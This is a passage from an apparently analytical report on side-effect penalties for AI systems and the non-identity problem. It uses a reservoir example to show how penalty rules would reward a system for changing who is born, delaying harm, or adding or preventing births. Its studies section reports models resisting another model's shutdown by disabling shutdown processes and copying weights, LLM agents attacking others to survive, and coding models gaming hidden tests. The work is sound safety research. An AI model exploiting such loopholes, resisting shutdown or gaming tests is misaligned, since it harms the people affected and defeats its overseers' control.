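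Comparing newcomers as groups also lets one newcomer's gain cancel another's loss. The penalty does not allow this for shared agents, so a designer who wants the same protection for newcomers has to compare them one by one.

### The matched penalty

The one-by-one version works as follows:

1. Forecast the baseline and the action world, and list everyone who lives in each.
2. Pair every shared agent with itself.
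3. Pair missing agents with added agents by a rule chosen in advance, using each agent at most once.
4. Work out the shortfall for each pair, as if the two agents were one.
5. Add up the results, and deal with any agents left unpaired by a second rule chosen in advance.

This procedure was put together here from the truncated difference in the AI papers and the philosophers' matching rules. For the reservoir it gives these scores:

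| Action | Shortfalls of Ann and Ben | Child in the baseline | Child in the action world | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: draw-down, different child | 0 | Cy, 8 | Dee, 3 | 5 |
| D′: draw-down, same child | 0 | Cy, 8 | Cy, 3 | 5 |
| E: repairs, different child | 0 | Cy, 8 | Eve, 12 | 0 |

The two draw-downs now get the same score, and the repairs incur no penalty. But the reservoir is an easy case, because there is only one way to pair one missing child with one added child.

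Suppose instead that two children, with 8 and 2, are born in the baseline, and two different children, with 3 and 7, are born in the action world.

| Pairing | Sum of losses | Sum of gains | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with 7, 2 with 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 with 3, 2 with 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both worlds have a total of 10, so total losses equal total gains under either pairing. The pairing changes only the size of both, and the formula then discards the gains. Better forecasts would not help the designer decide which pairing is correct, because none of the four children exists in both worlds, so no child has gone from 8 to 7 or from 8 to 3.

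### Matching by role

One way to pair newcomers is to compare whoever fills the same role, such as "Clare's child," in each world. Hare (2007) proposes a role-affecting approach of this kind in *Voices from another world*. It relies on the *de dicto* reading of a phrase. Read this way, "The next child would be better off with a full reservoir" is about the next child, whoever that is, rather than one particular child, which would be the *de re* reading. The sentence is true on this reading because the next child has 8 in the baseline and 3 under D. Wolf reached a similar pairing by arguing that the two children count as the same person. Under a role-based rule, they can be two different people, so the designer doesn't have to settle that dispute.

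Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, calls such a role a placeholder. He imagines his parents waiting a month and having a girl, Patricia, instead of him. They would have had only one of the two, so he and Patricia share a placeholder.

In *Infinite Utility*, Jonsson (2021) matches people by when they are born. In his simplified setting, one person is born at the start of each period. Jonsson assumes that a difference in identity makes no moral difference, and infers that we may reason as if the same person were born in a given period whatever we chose. In his example, conserving a resource gives each person 2, while depleting it gives the first two people 3 and everyone after them 1. When people are matched by period, depletion causes a loss of 1 to each person from the third onwards. In a forecast of ten periods, the penalty for these losses would be 8, even if the two worlds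 had nobody in common.

Real births do not come one per period, and a single extra birth can upset the matching. Suppose four children are born in the baseline with 8, 2, 8 and 2, in that order. The action adds a birth at the beginning, a child with 5, and four different children follow with 8, 2, 8 and 2. Matching by birth order compares 8 with 5, 2 with 8, 8 with 2, and 2 with 8, so the penalty is 9 even though the only thing that happened is that one more child was born.

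Matching by parents avoids this, because the extra child belongs to one family. It stops working once the action has changed who has children with whom, as it probably will over a century. Role-based matching therefore works much better for Clare's choice, or the next few births in the town, than for the town's population in a hundred years.

### Pairing as many people as possible

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, proposes a rule that does not depend on roles. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterparts. On this theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some counterpart of Bob, a person relevantly like him in another possible world, is a plumber. Lewis thought that context determines who counts as a counterpart. Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who could wait until she is 21 and have a child with a much better life.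 On Lewis's theory, we can truly say in one conversation that her child would be better off if she waited, and in another that it would be a different child. Meacham doesn't want the answer to whether she should wait to change with the conversation, so he fixes the counterparts with four conditions. Each applies only within the limits set by those before it:

1. **One-to-one function.** Nobody in one world has more than one counterpart in the other, and no two people share a counterpart.
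2. **Before-t match.** Everyone who exists before the time of the choice, t, is paired with someone in the other world who is exactly like them up to t. In practice, people already alive are paired with themselves.
3. **Saturation.** As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. **Minimization.** Among the pairings that remain, choose one that gives the option the least harm.

To measure an option's harm, Meacham takes each person who would exist if we chose it and finds the highest welfare that they or their counterparts have under any available option. He then adds up how far each person's welfare falls below that maximum. He assigns a person a welfare of 0 in any outcome where they have no counterpart. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

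We can see what each condition does by removing it. Without the first condition, the children with 3 and 7 could both be compared with the baseline child who has 2, and neither would count as a loss. Without the second, a loss to someone alive could go uncounted. Suppose the action lowers Ann from 10 to 8, while a newcomer has 10 in place of Cy's 8. Comparing Ann's 8 with Cy's 8, and the newcomer's 10 with Ann's baseline 10, gives a harm of 0. Without the third, the fourth would leave Dee with no counterpart, since that makes D's harm 0, and we would be back at the narrow restriction. Without the fourth, the children with 8 and 2 could be paired either way with those who have 3 and 7.

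The fourth condition selects the pairing with a penalty of 1. When the worlds have the same number of newcomers, this means ranking each world's newcomers by welfare and pairing them across worlds in order, from best off to worst off. The earth-mover distance in SafeLife does the same for kinds of objects, but it also counts gains. Ranking requires forecasting only how well off people will be, not who they will be or who their parents are.

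Unlike a penalty, Meacham's view has no baseline. In a choice between doing nothing and D, D does 5 units of harm, but doing nothing also does 2, because Ann and Ben each have 10 when they could have had 11. In a choice between doing nothing and E, doing nothing does 4 units of harm and E does none, so the repairs are required. A designer can turn his view into a penalty by replacing each person's peak welfare with the welfare of their counterpart in the baseline. Doing nothing then always scores 0, and the system may make the repairs but has no duty to.

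The second condition covers only people who are already alive, and this gap matters for long forecasts. Suppose the same two children will be born in both worlds, and the action takes one from 8 to 3 and the other from 2 to 7. The first child loses 5, but Meacham's conditions allow each child to be matched with the other, which reduces the measured harm to 1. He notes that adding matching conditions before the fourth would fit our judgements about identity better. One such condition would pair every agent who exists in both worlds with itself, born or unborn, and the action would then score 5.

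### Agents left over

If the two worlds contain different numbers of people, at least one person is left unpaired, and the earlier disputes still apply to anyone unpaired. Suppose Cy is the only child in the baseline. The table shows the score if the action leads to no child, and if it leads to two new children, one with 7 and one with −1, a life not worth living.

| Rule for unpaired agents | No child is born | Children with 7 and −1 are born |
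|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 1 |
| Count everyone, with 0 for not existing | 8 | 2 |
| Count only newcomers with lives not worth living | 0 | 2 |

In the last column, Cy is compared with the child who has 7, a loss of 1, and the miserable child has no counterpart. The bottom row shows Meacham's own treatment. He sums harm over the people in the chosen outcome, so a missing child without a counterpart is left out, and an added child without one is compared with 0.

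His treatment avoids the repugnant conclusion. Suppose the choice is between ten people with 100 units of welfare each and an enormous population with 1 each. Each of the ten has a counterpart in the enormous population who is 99 units worse off, so choosing that population does 990 units of harm, however large it is. The penalty on totals from the previous section would be zero for the same choice once the population was large enough.

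But Meacham's treatment can also favor an empty world. Suppose there are three options: create nobody, create two people with 5 and 10, or create two people with 6 and 9. Creating 5 and 10 does 1 unit of harm, because the first person could have had a counterpart with 6. Creating 6 and 9 also does 1, because the second could have had a counterpart with 10. Creating nobody does none, so it is the only permissible choice. Meacham admits that this looks odd. Each pair would be permissible if the only alternative were to create nobody, and he suggests that we assume a further option can't change that, a principle his view rejects.

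If the baseline is 5 and 10, an action that leads to 6 and 9 gets a penalty of 1, and an action that leads to no births gets a penalty of 0. Parfit's paper opens with a larger example, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that makes them unable to have children. A penalty that ignores missing agents would be 0 for this choice, even though it ends human history. Parfit thinks it would probably be very much worse if history ended this way.

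Counting unpaired missing agents prevents this without bringing back the either-world count's fixed penalty for replacing people. If the new children live as well as the missing ones, the system is penalized only for a net fall in numbers. Ten fewer births, at 8 each, would add a penalty of 80. The penalty would still build in a view about how many children the town should have, since it would apply when births fall but not when extra happy children are born.

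### How much a stand-in's loss should weigh

So far, the gap between Cy's 8 and Dee's 3 has counted as much as a fall from 8 to 3 in one person's life. Let w again be the weight on a loss between two people, so that D scores 5w. A weight of 1 expresses what Parfit calls the No Difference View. Jonsson quotes the philosopher Tim Mulgan's statement of this view, that discovering a same-people choice is actually a different-people choice "should make no difference to our moral deliberations". A weight between 0 and 1 expresses what Parfit calls the Two-Tier View.

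Over a long forecast, the weight w works like a discount rate with a floor. Suppose an action leaves everyone in some future year one unit worse off than their counterpart. If a share s of them exists in both worlds, the average loss counts as s + w(1 − s). In the simple population model where all births differ at once, s is a quarter after 60 years, so with w = ½ the loss counts as 0.625. After 80 years, no one exists in both worlds, and the loss counts as 0.5 from then on. A 5% discount rate would reduce the loss to about 0.02 after 80 years and keep shrinking it.

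Parfit's main argument against the Two-Tier View uses three outcomes. The figures are lengths of life, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | – |
| B | 80 | – | 60 |
| C | – | 60 | 80 |

Each outcome contains one life of 60 years and one of 80, so Parfit regards all three as equally good. On the Two-Tier View, B is better than A, because Tom's extra 20 years count in full and the 20-year difference between Dick and Harry counts for less. By the same reasoning, C is better than B and A is better than C, so the ranking is circular.

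A penalty with one fixed baseline avoids the contradiction because it never has to rank all three worlds. But the circle appears when the baseline changes. With w = ½ and A as the baseline, the penalty is 10 for moving to B and 20 for moving to C. With B as the baseline, the penalty is 10 for moving to C and 20 for moving to A. So the move with the smallest penalty depends on which of the three equally good worlds the system started from. With w = 1, the penalty is 20 for every move.

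One case also makes the Two-Tier View attractive. Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or make the next person to exist Jane, who will live to 80, rather than Sally, who will live to 60. Many of us would give Jack the extra year. Parfit accepts that this may be what we ought to do, but he denies that it makes the outcome better. He compares it to saving our own child from drowning instead of two strangers, which we may do even though the outcome isn't better. He also warns that if each generation puts its own small benefits first, the quality of life could keep falling until people have together wrecked the Earth.

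The example gives a designer less reason to choose a low w than it seems to, because our intuition about Jack depends on his being alive now. Cy exists in both the baseline and D′, but he is not alive when the system chooses between D and D′. A designer who shares the intuition about Jack could give extra weight to losses of people already living, which would protect Jack and leave D and D′ with equal scores.

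### Harmless orders, harmful acts

A weight below 1 also requires a clear line between losses to the same person and losses through a stand-in. Tomlin describes cases in which where that line falls depends on whether we consider each act alone or all the acts together. In one, a commanding officer orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. Many years later, each mine seriously injures a child who steps on it. If the soldiers lay 1,000 or more mines, families leave the area, and different children are born.

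None of the injured children would have existed without the order, so the order makes none of them worse off. But if any one soldier had not laid his mine, the families would still have left, the same children would have been born, and one of them would have escaped injury. Each soldier therefore harms a child, even though the order that led to all 2,000 injuries harms nobody.

Suppose each injury counts as a loss of 1, and losses through a stand-in are weighted by w. The penalty is then 2,000w if it applies to the order as a whole, and adds up to 2,000 if it applies to each soldier's act separately. These totals are equal only if w is 1. Tomlin considers a view on which harms are twice as hard to justify as losses through a stand-in, which makes w = ½ and the totals 1,000 and 2,000.

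Now suppose the officer can press a button that releases all 2,000 mines at once. This single act scores 2,000w. Tomlin asks what we should say if the button would also injure one more child. If that child would have existed anyway, the button scores 2,000w + 1, which is less than the total of 2,000 for the soldiers' separate acts whenever w is below 0.9995. The discount then favours the button, even though pressing it injures the same 2,000 children and one more.

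Some philosophers told Tomlin that such cases seriously undermine the view that harm to a particular person matters more. Others were unmoved, since groups of acts cause puzzles throughout ethics. Tomlin thinks the cases might push us towards the No Difference View, but he also looks for the best reply on behalf of its opponents. One possibility is to judge the order harmless and the acts harmful, but that gives no guidance if one person does both. He imagines the head of a company that owns factories on two lakes, who must decide whether to fire the pollution monitors at both. If she does, each monitor will move to the other lake and have a different child there from the one they would otherwise have had. Each firing harms the child of the other monitor, while the policy of firing both harms nobody. On this reply, her policy would be permissible but neither firing would be.

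Treating the policy and the acts alike would be more consistent. Tomlin suggests that this makes most sense when the person at the top has authority over the others and intends what they do. The officer's order and the soldiers' acts then form one course of action, and its losses count as losses through a stand-in. When an official relaxes a rule and foresees that independent companies will pollute, the losses count more like harms. Tomlin notes that this reverses the usual view of intermediaries, in which someone who sells a gun to a likely attacker normally bears less blame than the attacker. Here, harm through independent people is harder to justify than harm under direct command. An AI system that let 2,000 firms do damage might therefore not get the discount it would get for doing the same damage through 2,000 machines it controlled directly.

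With w = 1, none of this affects the size of the penalty in the landmine case. The penalty can still depend on whether the designer scores single actions or a whole policy. In another of Tomlin's examples, a country's emissions pass two thresholds. Past one, the plant that provides most of the country's income dies out, and past the other, floods cause a migration that changes who is born. No single emission makes a difference to either outcome. The narrow restriction gives 0 both for each emission and for the policy of not cutting emissions. The matched penalty also gives 0 for each emission, but it counts the loss if the designer applies it to the whole policy.

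### A loss that belongs to nobody

Under the matched penalty, D scores 5 even though it leaves nobody worse off. A penalty with stand-ins therefore seems to conflict with the person-affecting intuition behind the narrow restriction.

Meacham partly concedes this. He allows that a critic could reasonably call his view only "person-affecting-ish", but he thinks it is interesting under any name if it solves Parfit's problems. He adds that people who reject counterpart theory can still use the procedure, though they will have less reason to. Jonsson goes further, saying that his own approach is not person-centred. It can even conflict with the rule that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone in it. For example, a clinic might implant two stored embryos in the reverse of the baseline order, raising one child's welfare from 2 to 3 and the other's from 8 to 9. Both children gain, but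 if the second-born child has 8 in the baseline and 3 now, matching by birth order gives a loss of 5. Pairing shared agents with themselves first removes this conflict, so the objection applies fully only to people who exist in just one of the two worlds.

For those people, Parfit denies that the comparison leaves persons out. It measures how much each outcome benefits the people who live in it, and every benefit in the sum goes to someone. He takes more seriously the view that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs somebody, and grants that this view has psychological and moral force. He answers that giving people no grounds for complaint is only part of morality, since we can also give them reasons to be grateful. A penalty depends less on this answer than a moral theory does, because it can record that the town's next child will do badly without implying that the system wronged Dee or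 identifying a victim.

*Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes Parfit asking in 1983 whether people who discuss social policy should pretend that depletion is against the interests of those who live later. He said he would be tempted to suppress the argument behind the identity problem, because he didn't want anyone to conclude that distant effects matter less. Matching makes the pretence unnecessary, because the designer can state that Dee and Cy are different people and that the formula compares them anyway.

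The charge that the matching rule is chosen to produce the right verdicts is harder to answer. Meacham tests a rule by whether it stays the same across contexts, fits our ordinary judgements about who is who, and yields plausible prescriptions when combined with the correct moral theory. He acknowledges that the last test is delicate, because we are still trying to find the correct theory, and proposes to judge the rule and the theory as a pair. That works for the draw-down and the repairs, where most people have a firm view. But for the children with 8 and 2 and those with 3 and 7, few people have a firm view of whether the loss is 1 or 5. The designer must still pick a number, and a system that has learned the rule may find ways to exploit it.

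## What would each rule reward an AI system for doing?

So far, each rule has scored actions from a fixed table. A system that maximises reward searches for its own plans and picks the one with the highest task reward minus β times the penalty. If two plans do the same damage but one has a smaller penalty, the system will give up task reward worth up to β times the difference in penalties to use that plan. This limit measures how strongly the rule rewards choosing the plan with the smaller penalty. The amounts below are this report's own calculations from the formulas, with β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

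### Changing who is born

Suppose the draw-down earns the system 6 units of task reward if Cy is born as usual. The system could also run the pumps at night. The noise wakes the town, Cy's parents conceive at a different moment, and Dee is born instead. Night pumping costs the system 1 unit. Under the narrow restriction, which counts only agents present in both worlds, the plans compare as follows:

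| Plan | Task reward | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D′: draw-down, Cy is born | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| D: draw-down with night pumping, Dee is born | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The system pumps at night, and it would choose D over D′ as long as the noise reduced its reward by less than 5 units. The next child has a welfare of 3 either way. Raising β to 2 makes D′ worse than doing nothing, as the designer intended, but the reward for D is still 5.

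The system doesn't need to understand conception or know who will be born to find this plan. If its simulator includes births, the system will learn by trial and error that noisy plans score better. Limiting the impact measure to predictable effects, as Naiff and Goel suggest, would not help here, because the system can predict that Cy won't be born even if it can't predict that Dee will be.

The narrow restriction also rewards delay. Suppose a town has 100 births a year and everyone lives to 80, so it has 8,000 residents. A shortage reduces the lifetime welfare of everyone alive at the time by 1 unit. If every birth after the action differs from the baseline, a shortage in year 10 affects 7,000 shared agents and has a penalty of 7,000. In year 60 the penalty is 2,000, and from year 80 it is 0. Until then, each decade of delay lowers the penalty by 1,000, even without a discount rate. The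 system could use up a deep aquifer first, so that the shortage comes only after everyone whose loss counts has died.

The system could also reduce the penalty by making the populations of the two worlds diverge faster. If the differences spread over a century, the two worlds still share 90% of their residents after 40 years, and a shortage in that year has a penalty of 7,200. If every birth differs from the start, they share only half, and the penalty is 4,000. The system would therefore give up as much as 3,200 units to disturb the whole town's routines immediately.

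### Keeping births on schedule

The either-world count mainly discourages the system from acting. But if the task reward is high enough for the system to act anyway, the count gives it a reason to control who is born. The count penalizes the draw-down by 8 if Dee is born and by 5 if Cy is born, so the system would give up as much as 3 units of task reward to make sure Cy is born. It penalizes the repairs by 8 if Eve is born, but by 0 if Cy is born and does at least as well as he would have without them. The system would therefore give up as much as 8 units to make the repairs without changing who is born. To do that, it would have to predict when each couple in the town would have conceived and get them to conceive at that moment, which few people would want a reservoir controller to do.

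If the system fails and Dee is born, it has no further reason to look after her as long as her life is worth living. This rule also rewards delay, because it counts losses to added agents only if their welfare falls below zero.

### Adding and replacing people

The matched penalty, which compares Cy with a counterpart, scores both draw-downs at 5, so the system no longer gains by pumping at night. If losses through a counterpart count for only half, D scores 2.5, and the system would still give up to 2.5 units to have Dee born instead of Cy.

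Pairing newcomers to minimize the penalty gives the system a reason to bring about extra births. If Dee exists with 3 in place of Cy with 8, the penalty is 5. Suppose the system also brings about the birth of a child with 8. The pairing with the lowest penalty now matches Cy with that child and leaves Dee unpaired. Her life is worth living, so she adds nothing and the penalty falls to 0. The system would give up as much as 5 units to bring about the extra birth, although Dee still has 3. An extra child with 6 would lower the penalty to 2. If the rule covers everyone, a birth outside the town, in a place with plenty of water, would lower the penalty just as much.

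A designer could use the pairing with the highest penalty, which compares Cy with Dee and keeps the penalty at 5. But this also penalizes harmless changes. If two children with 8 and 2 replace two others with 8 and 2, this rule gives a penalty of 6. Matching by parents stops the system from using births in other families to lower the penalty, as long as the same couples have children together.

The system could also prevent the birth. If the rule ignores unpaired agents, a draw-down after which no child is born scores 0, and the system would give up as many as 5 units to have nobody born instead of Dee. Counting Cy's missing life as a loss of 8 removes this incentive but does nothing about the extra birth.

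If a designer compares only the total welfare of the two worlds, newcomers can also make up for losses to people who are already alive. Suppose an action lowers Ann and Ben from 10 to 5 each and leaves Cy at 8. The total falls from 28 to 18, so the penalty is 10. Adding ten newcomers with a welfare of 1 each brings the total back to 28 and removes the penalty. The system would therefore give up as much as 10 units of reward to cause those ten births, even though they do nothing for Ann and Ben.

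Measuring welfare at one moment instead of over whole lives creates another loophole. If the system's plan kills Ann, and a newcomer is as well off 30 years later as Ann would have been, a measurement taken then gives no penalty for replacing her. Pairing people with themselves first doesn't help, because Ann isn't on the list of people alive that year.

Identity-first pairing over whole lives blocks two of these strategies. Ann lives in both worlds, so the rule compares her shortened life with the life she would have had. If her lifetime welfare falls from 10 to 5, the penalty is 5, whoever comes after her. In the example with ten newcomers, Ann's and Ben's losses still add up to 10. But the rule doesn't stop the system from adding a second newcomer to cancel the gap between Cy and Dee, because Cy, Dee and the second newcomer each exist in only one world and so can't be paired with themselves.

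If a designer decides that some programs have welfare, a system might add one with a score of 8 far more easily than it could bring about the birth of a happy child. The measures of a system's own abilities have a related weakness. Naiff and Goel explain that a penalty on gaining abilities can fail if the system builds a second system that gains them instead. This works only if the first system doesn't control the second when the second starts to act, since otherwise the second system's actions count as the first's. A penalty on losing abilities doesn't have this weakness.

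### When a system has a reason to control who exists

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general test for incentives like these. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram. The points in the diagram stand for the system's decision, its reward and all other variables, and the arrows show which variables affect which.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its reward by way of X. To check, take the best available plan and change only X, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision. Everything else that the plan affects stays as it was, apart from whatever depends on X. If the expected reward changes, and does so for every plan that is equally good, the incentive exists. Formally, for every optimal plan,

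E[U, with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward and both expectations depend on what the system knows when it decides.

In the reservoir example, let X be who is born. The best plan under the narrow restriction is D, with a reward of 5 after the penalty. If we keep the pumps and the low water but set X to its baseline value, Cy is born, his shortfall is 5, and the reward falls to 0. Because the reward changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive on who is born.

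A designer can often see the risk without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The narrow restriction has such a chain, because the action affects who is born, which affects which losses the penalty counts. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show how strong an incentive is. For example, the matched penalty also has such a chain, since it depends on how well off the newcomers are, but its reward for choosing D over D′ is zero.

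The test leaves out side effects. If a system's reward doesn't depend on births, the system has no instrumental incentive to change them, even though it changes them whenever it wakes somebody up. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention. In its account, a system intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility, so intention requires the same chain of arrows.

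A designer can't stop an AI system's actions from affecting who is born, because a few seconds' delay is enough to change which child is conceived. It is easier to stop who is born from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and so has an incentive to make its users' opinions more predictable. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from each user's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing a user's opinions.

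### Holding the population at its baseline value

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence, as a person's political beliefs might be. Their objective rewards a system only for the effects of its action that don't pass through the delicate part:

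objective(a) = U(a, Z as it would be under the default action)

Here a is the action being assessed and Z is the delicate part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

The new objective is tested on a small board where a system tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the new objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing therefore doesn't increase the reward, and the system takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the system takes the short path.

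For the reservoir, let Z be the list of everyone who is ever born. The penalty then becomes

penalty = Σ over baseline agents i of max(0, vᵢ(baseline) − vᵢ(action, with the baseline population))

For D, the system works out what would happen if it drew the water down and Ann, Ben and Cy existed as in the baseline. Cy would have 3 instead of 8, so the penalty for D is 5, the same as for D′. Night pumping now lowers the reward after the penalty from 1 to 0. If Cy would benefit from the repairs as Eve does, the penalty for E is 0. Extra births don't affect the penalty, because newcomers aren't on the list. Delay doesn't reduce it either, because the list still contains everyone who would have been alive in year 80.

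The list should record who is ever born rather than who is alive at a given time. Otherwise, the objective would treat Ann as alive even after the system had killed her, and her death would not count. To forecast Z, the designer needs Farquhar and colleagues' more principled option, which simulates how Z would develop under a trusted default policy. They also allow designers to freeze Z at its present value as a rough substitute, but that would not work here, because today's list of residents doesn't include Cy and both draw-downs would score 0.

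Task reward can depend on births too. A system rewarded for keeping the reservoir full would get more reward if fewer people lived in the town, because they would use less water. To remove this incentive, the designer has to calculate the task reward using the baseline population as well. The system would then plan the water supply for the wrong number of people whenever its action changes the population.

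### What the remedy costs

The first drawback is that the system has to estimate Cy's welfare in a world where he doesn't exist. This is easier to make sense of than a value for not existing, because it means estimating how well Cy would live if he were born into a town with little water. In the example, D′ provides this information. In practice, the system would have to simulate a world that its action will not produce.

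Experiments can't generally replace the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects their objective requires. The problem arises when the action changes something that affects both the delicate part and the reward. Suppose the draw-down changes a family's routine, which affects when the parents conceive and how they bring up the child. To work out Cy's welfare, the system has to use the old routine for his conception and the new one for his childhood. No family lives like that, so nobody can observe the result. Simulated environments can provide the answer if the designer accepts further assumptions about how the causes work.

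The simulated world also becomes stranger over time. Suppose the father of Cy's daughter moved to the town for a job at the waterworks, and the action closes the waterworks. The system would have to imagine that she is born anyway and guess what her childhood would be like.

The second serious drawback is that the objective ignores every effect that works only through who is born. In Parfit's example of two medical programmes, cancelling the tests before conception scores 0, as it does under the narrow restriction, because the children on the baseline list, whose mothers waited, would not have had the disability. Holding the population fixed therefore solves the non-identity problem for depletion, where the damage reaches people through the water. It does not solve it for Clare, because her decision to conceive now rather than later affects her child's life only by determining which child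 she has.

The penalty would also be 0 if an action's only effect was to prevent all future births, or to replace Cy with a child whose inherited disease made life not worth living.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, such blindness is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that changes nobody aims for are unlikely to do harm. Who is born might meet this condition for many actions, since randomly changing the timing of conceptions will often leave the next generation about as well off as it would have been. The number of people born is less likely to meet it, because a system that raises housing prices could reduce births for decades without having any incentive to do so.

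### What researchers have observed

All these incentives follow from the formulas, but a trained system might not act on them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three stages. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning method would find that behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the system does it. The calculations above show only that the incentives are present. As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a system with one of these penalties where its actions could change who exists.

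The closest experiments concern who uses a service. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender can become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They simulated a recommender whose users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. In one version, 20 recommenders trained side by side, and copies of the most accurate ones replaced the least accurate at regular intervals. With this selection, the user base changed faster and, once accuracy was above 60%, changed more than it did at the same accuracy without selection. Both versions used the same accuracy measure, so the incentive to change the user base existed in both but became visible with selection. However, Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users into their simulation, and the users who left had only stopped using the service.

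Farquhar and colleagues tried their objective in the same kind of simulation, treating users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately influence. The objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The makeup of the user base kept changing at much the same rate, as intended. A designer who wants to protect who exists would have to treat the makeup of the user base as delicate instead.

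A population can also change in a system's favour without the system seeking it. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) study a model that predicts well for some groups and poorly for others, assuming that well-served groups grow and poorly served ones shrink. They prove that if nobody retrains the model, its average accuracy never falls below its starting level, and only the best-served group remains in the long run. Suppose accuracy is 90% for one group and 60% for another of the same size. The average rises from 75% to 90% once the second group has gone, although nobody gets better predictions. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that competing systems that keep learning from the users who choose them can similarly become too specialised to serve anyone else. A penalty that averages welfare over whoever is present would be open to the same effect.

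Language models have added and removed simulated agents when those actions were available. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents run by language models on a board where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. With plenty of energy, the agents reproduced without being told to. When two agents were about to run out, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Several other models never attacked. The rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. The prompt listed the available actions, and the experiment included no side-effect penalty.

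*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tried to prevent another model's shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. Some disabled shutdown processes or copied the other model's weights, the numbers that define it, to another server. The researchers' tentative explanations include imitation of human behaviour and a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). A penalty on welfare losses might strengthen this tendency if it counted software agents, but the study did not test such a penalty.

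There is better evidence that trained systems exploit gaps in a scoring rule. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) measures this in leading coding models, which learn largely from rewards for passing hidden tests. The models differed in how often they tried to get the reward without doing the task as intended, and in how far they went to get it. Some did so even after recognising that they were in a test environment. This is a reason to take loopholes in a penalty seriously, but it doesn't show that a system would find the ones described here.

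### Which rule rewards what

The table gives the most task reward that a system would give up for each strategy. The last column shows whether the system gains by delaying damage until the two worlds hold different people. All rows use welfare over whole lives. The matched penalties pair shared agents with themselves first, then use the pairing with the lowest penalty for newcomers, and they give full weight to losses through a counterpart. When only total welfare counts, the penalty for the draw-down is 3 instead of 5, because Ann and Ben gain 1 each (11 + 11 + 3 = 25, against 28 in the baseline), so adding a child with welfare 8 reduces the penalty by only 3. A rule with zeros can still be unsafe. The either-world count rewards the system for controlling conceptions so that the baseline children are born, and the fixed baseline population has zeros because it completely ignores changes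 in who is born.

| Rule | Have Dee born instead of Cy | Add a child with 8 to offset Dee's 3 | Have no child born instead of Dee | Add ten people with 1 to offset Ann's and Ben's losses | Delay the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow restriction | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Either-world count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Total welfare of each world | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | no |
| Matched penalty, unpaired agents ignored | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | no |
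| Matched penalty, unpaired agents counted | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Baseline population held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

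## Can the penalty be avoided by splitting an action into steps?

The loopholes described so far all involve a single decision, but a system that runs a reservoir makes thousands. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each decision separately with doing nothing from then on. If the system can change who is born, it can therefore replace Cy with Dee in two steps, and the formula never compares the two children.

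### Replacing a child in two steps

Suppose the system freezes new water connections in the town. Cy's parents had planned to build a larger house, and because of the freeze they decide not to have a child. A year later, the system lifts the freeze and draws the reservoir down to meet the extra demand. The couple change their minds and have Dee. The result is the same as under action D, with Dee at 3 instead of Cy at 8.

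The formula scores the freeze by comparing a world in which Cy is born to one in which no child is born, so Cy has no counterpart. It scores the lifting of the freeze by comparing a world with no child to one that contains Dee, so Dee has no counterpart either. The scores in the table come from applying the earlier formulas, not from a published source.

| Rule | D in one step | Freeze | Lifting the freeze | Total for two steps |
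|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched penalty, unpaired agents ignored | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched penalty, missing agents counted | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Narrow restriction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either-world count | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total welfare of each world | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the matched penalty ignores unpaired agents, splitting the action lowers the penalty by 5. If it counts missing agents in full, splitting raises the penalty from 5 to 8. Making the repairs in two steps, so that Eve is born after a freeze, also raises their penalty from 0 to 8.

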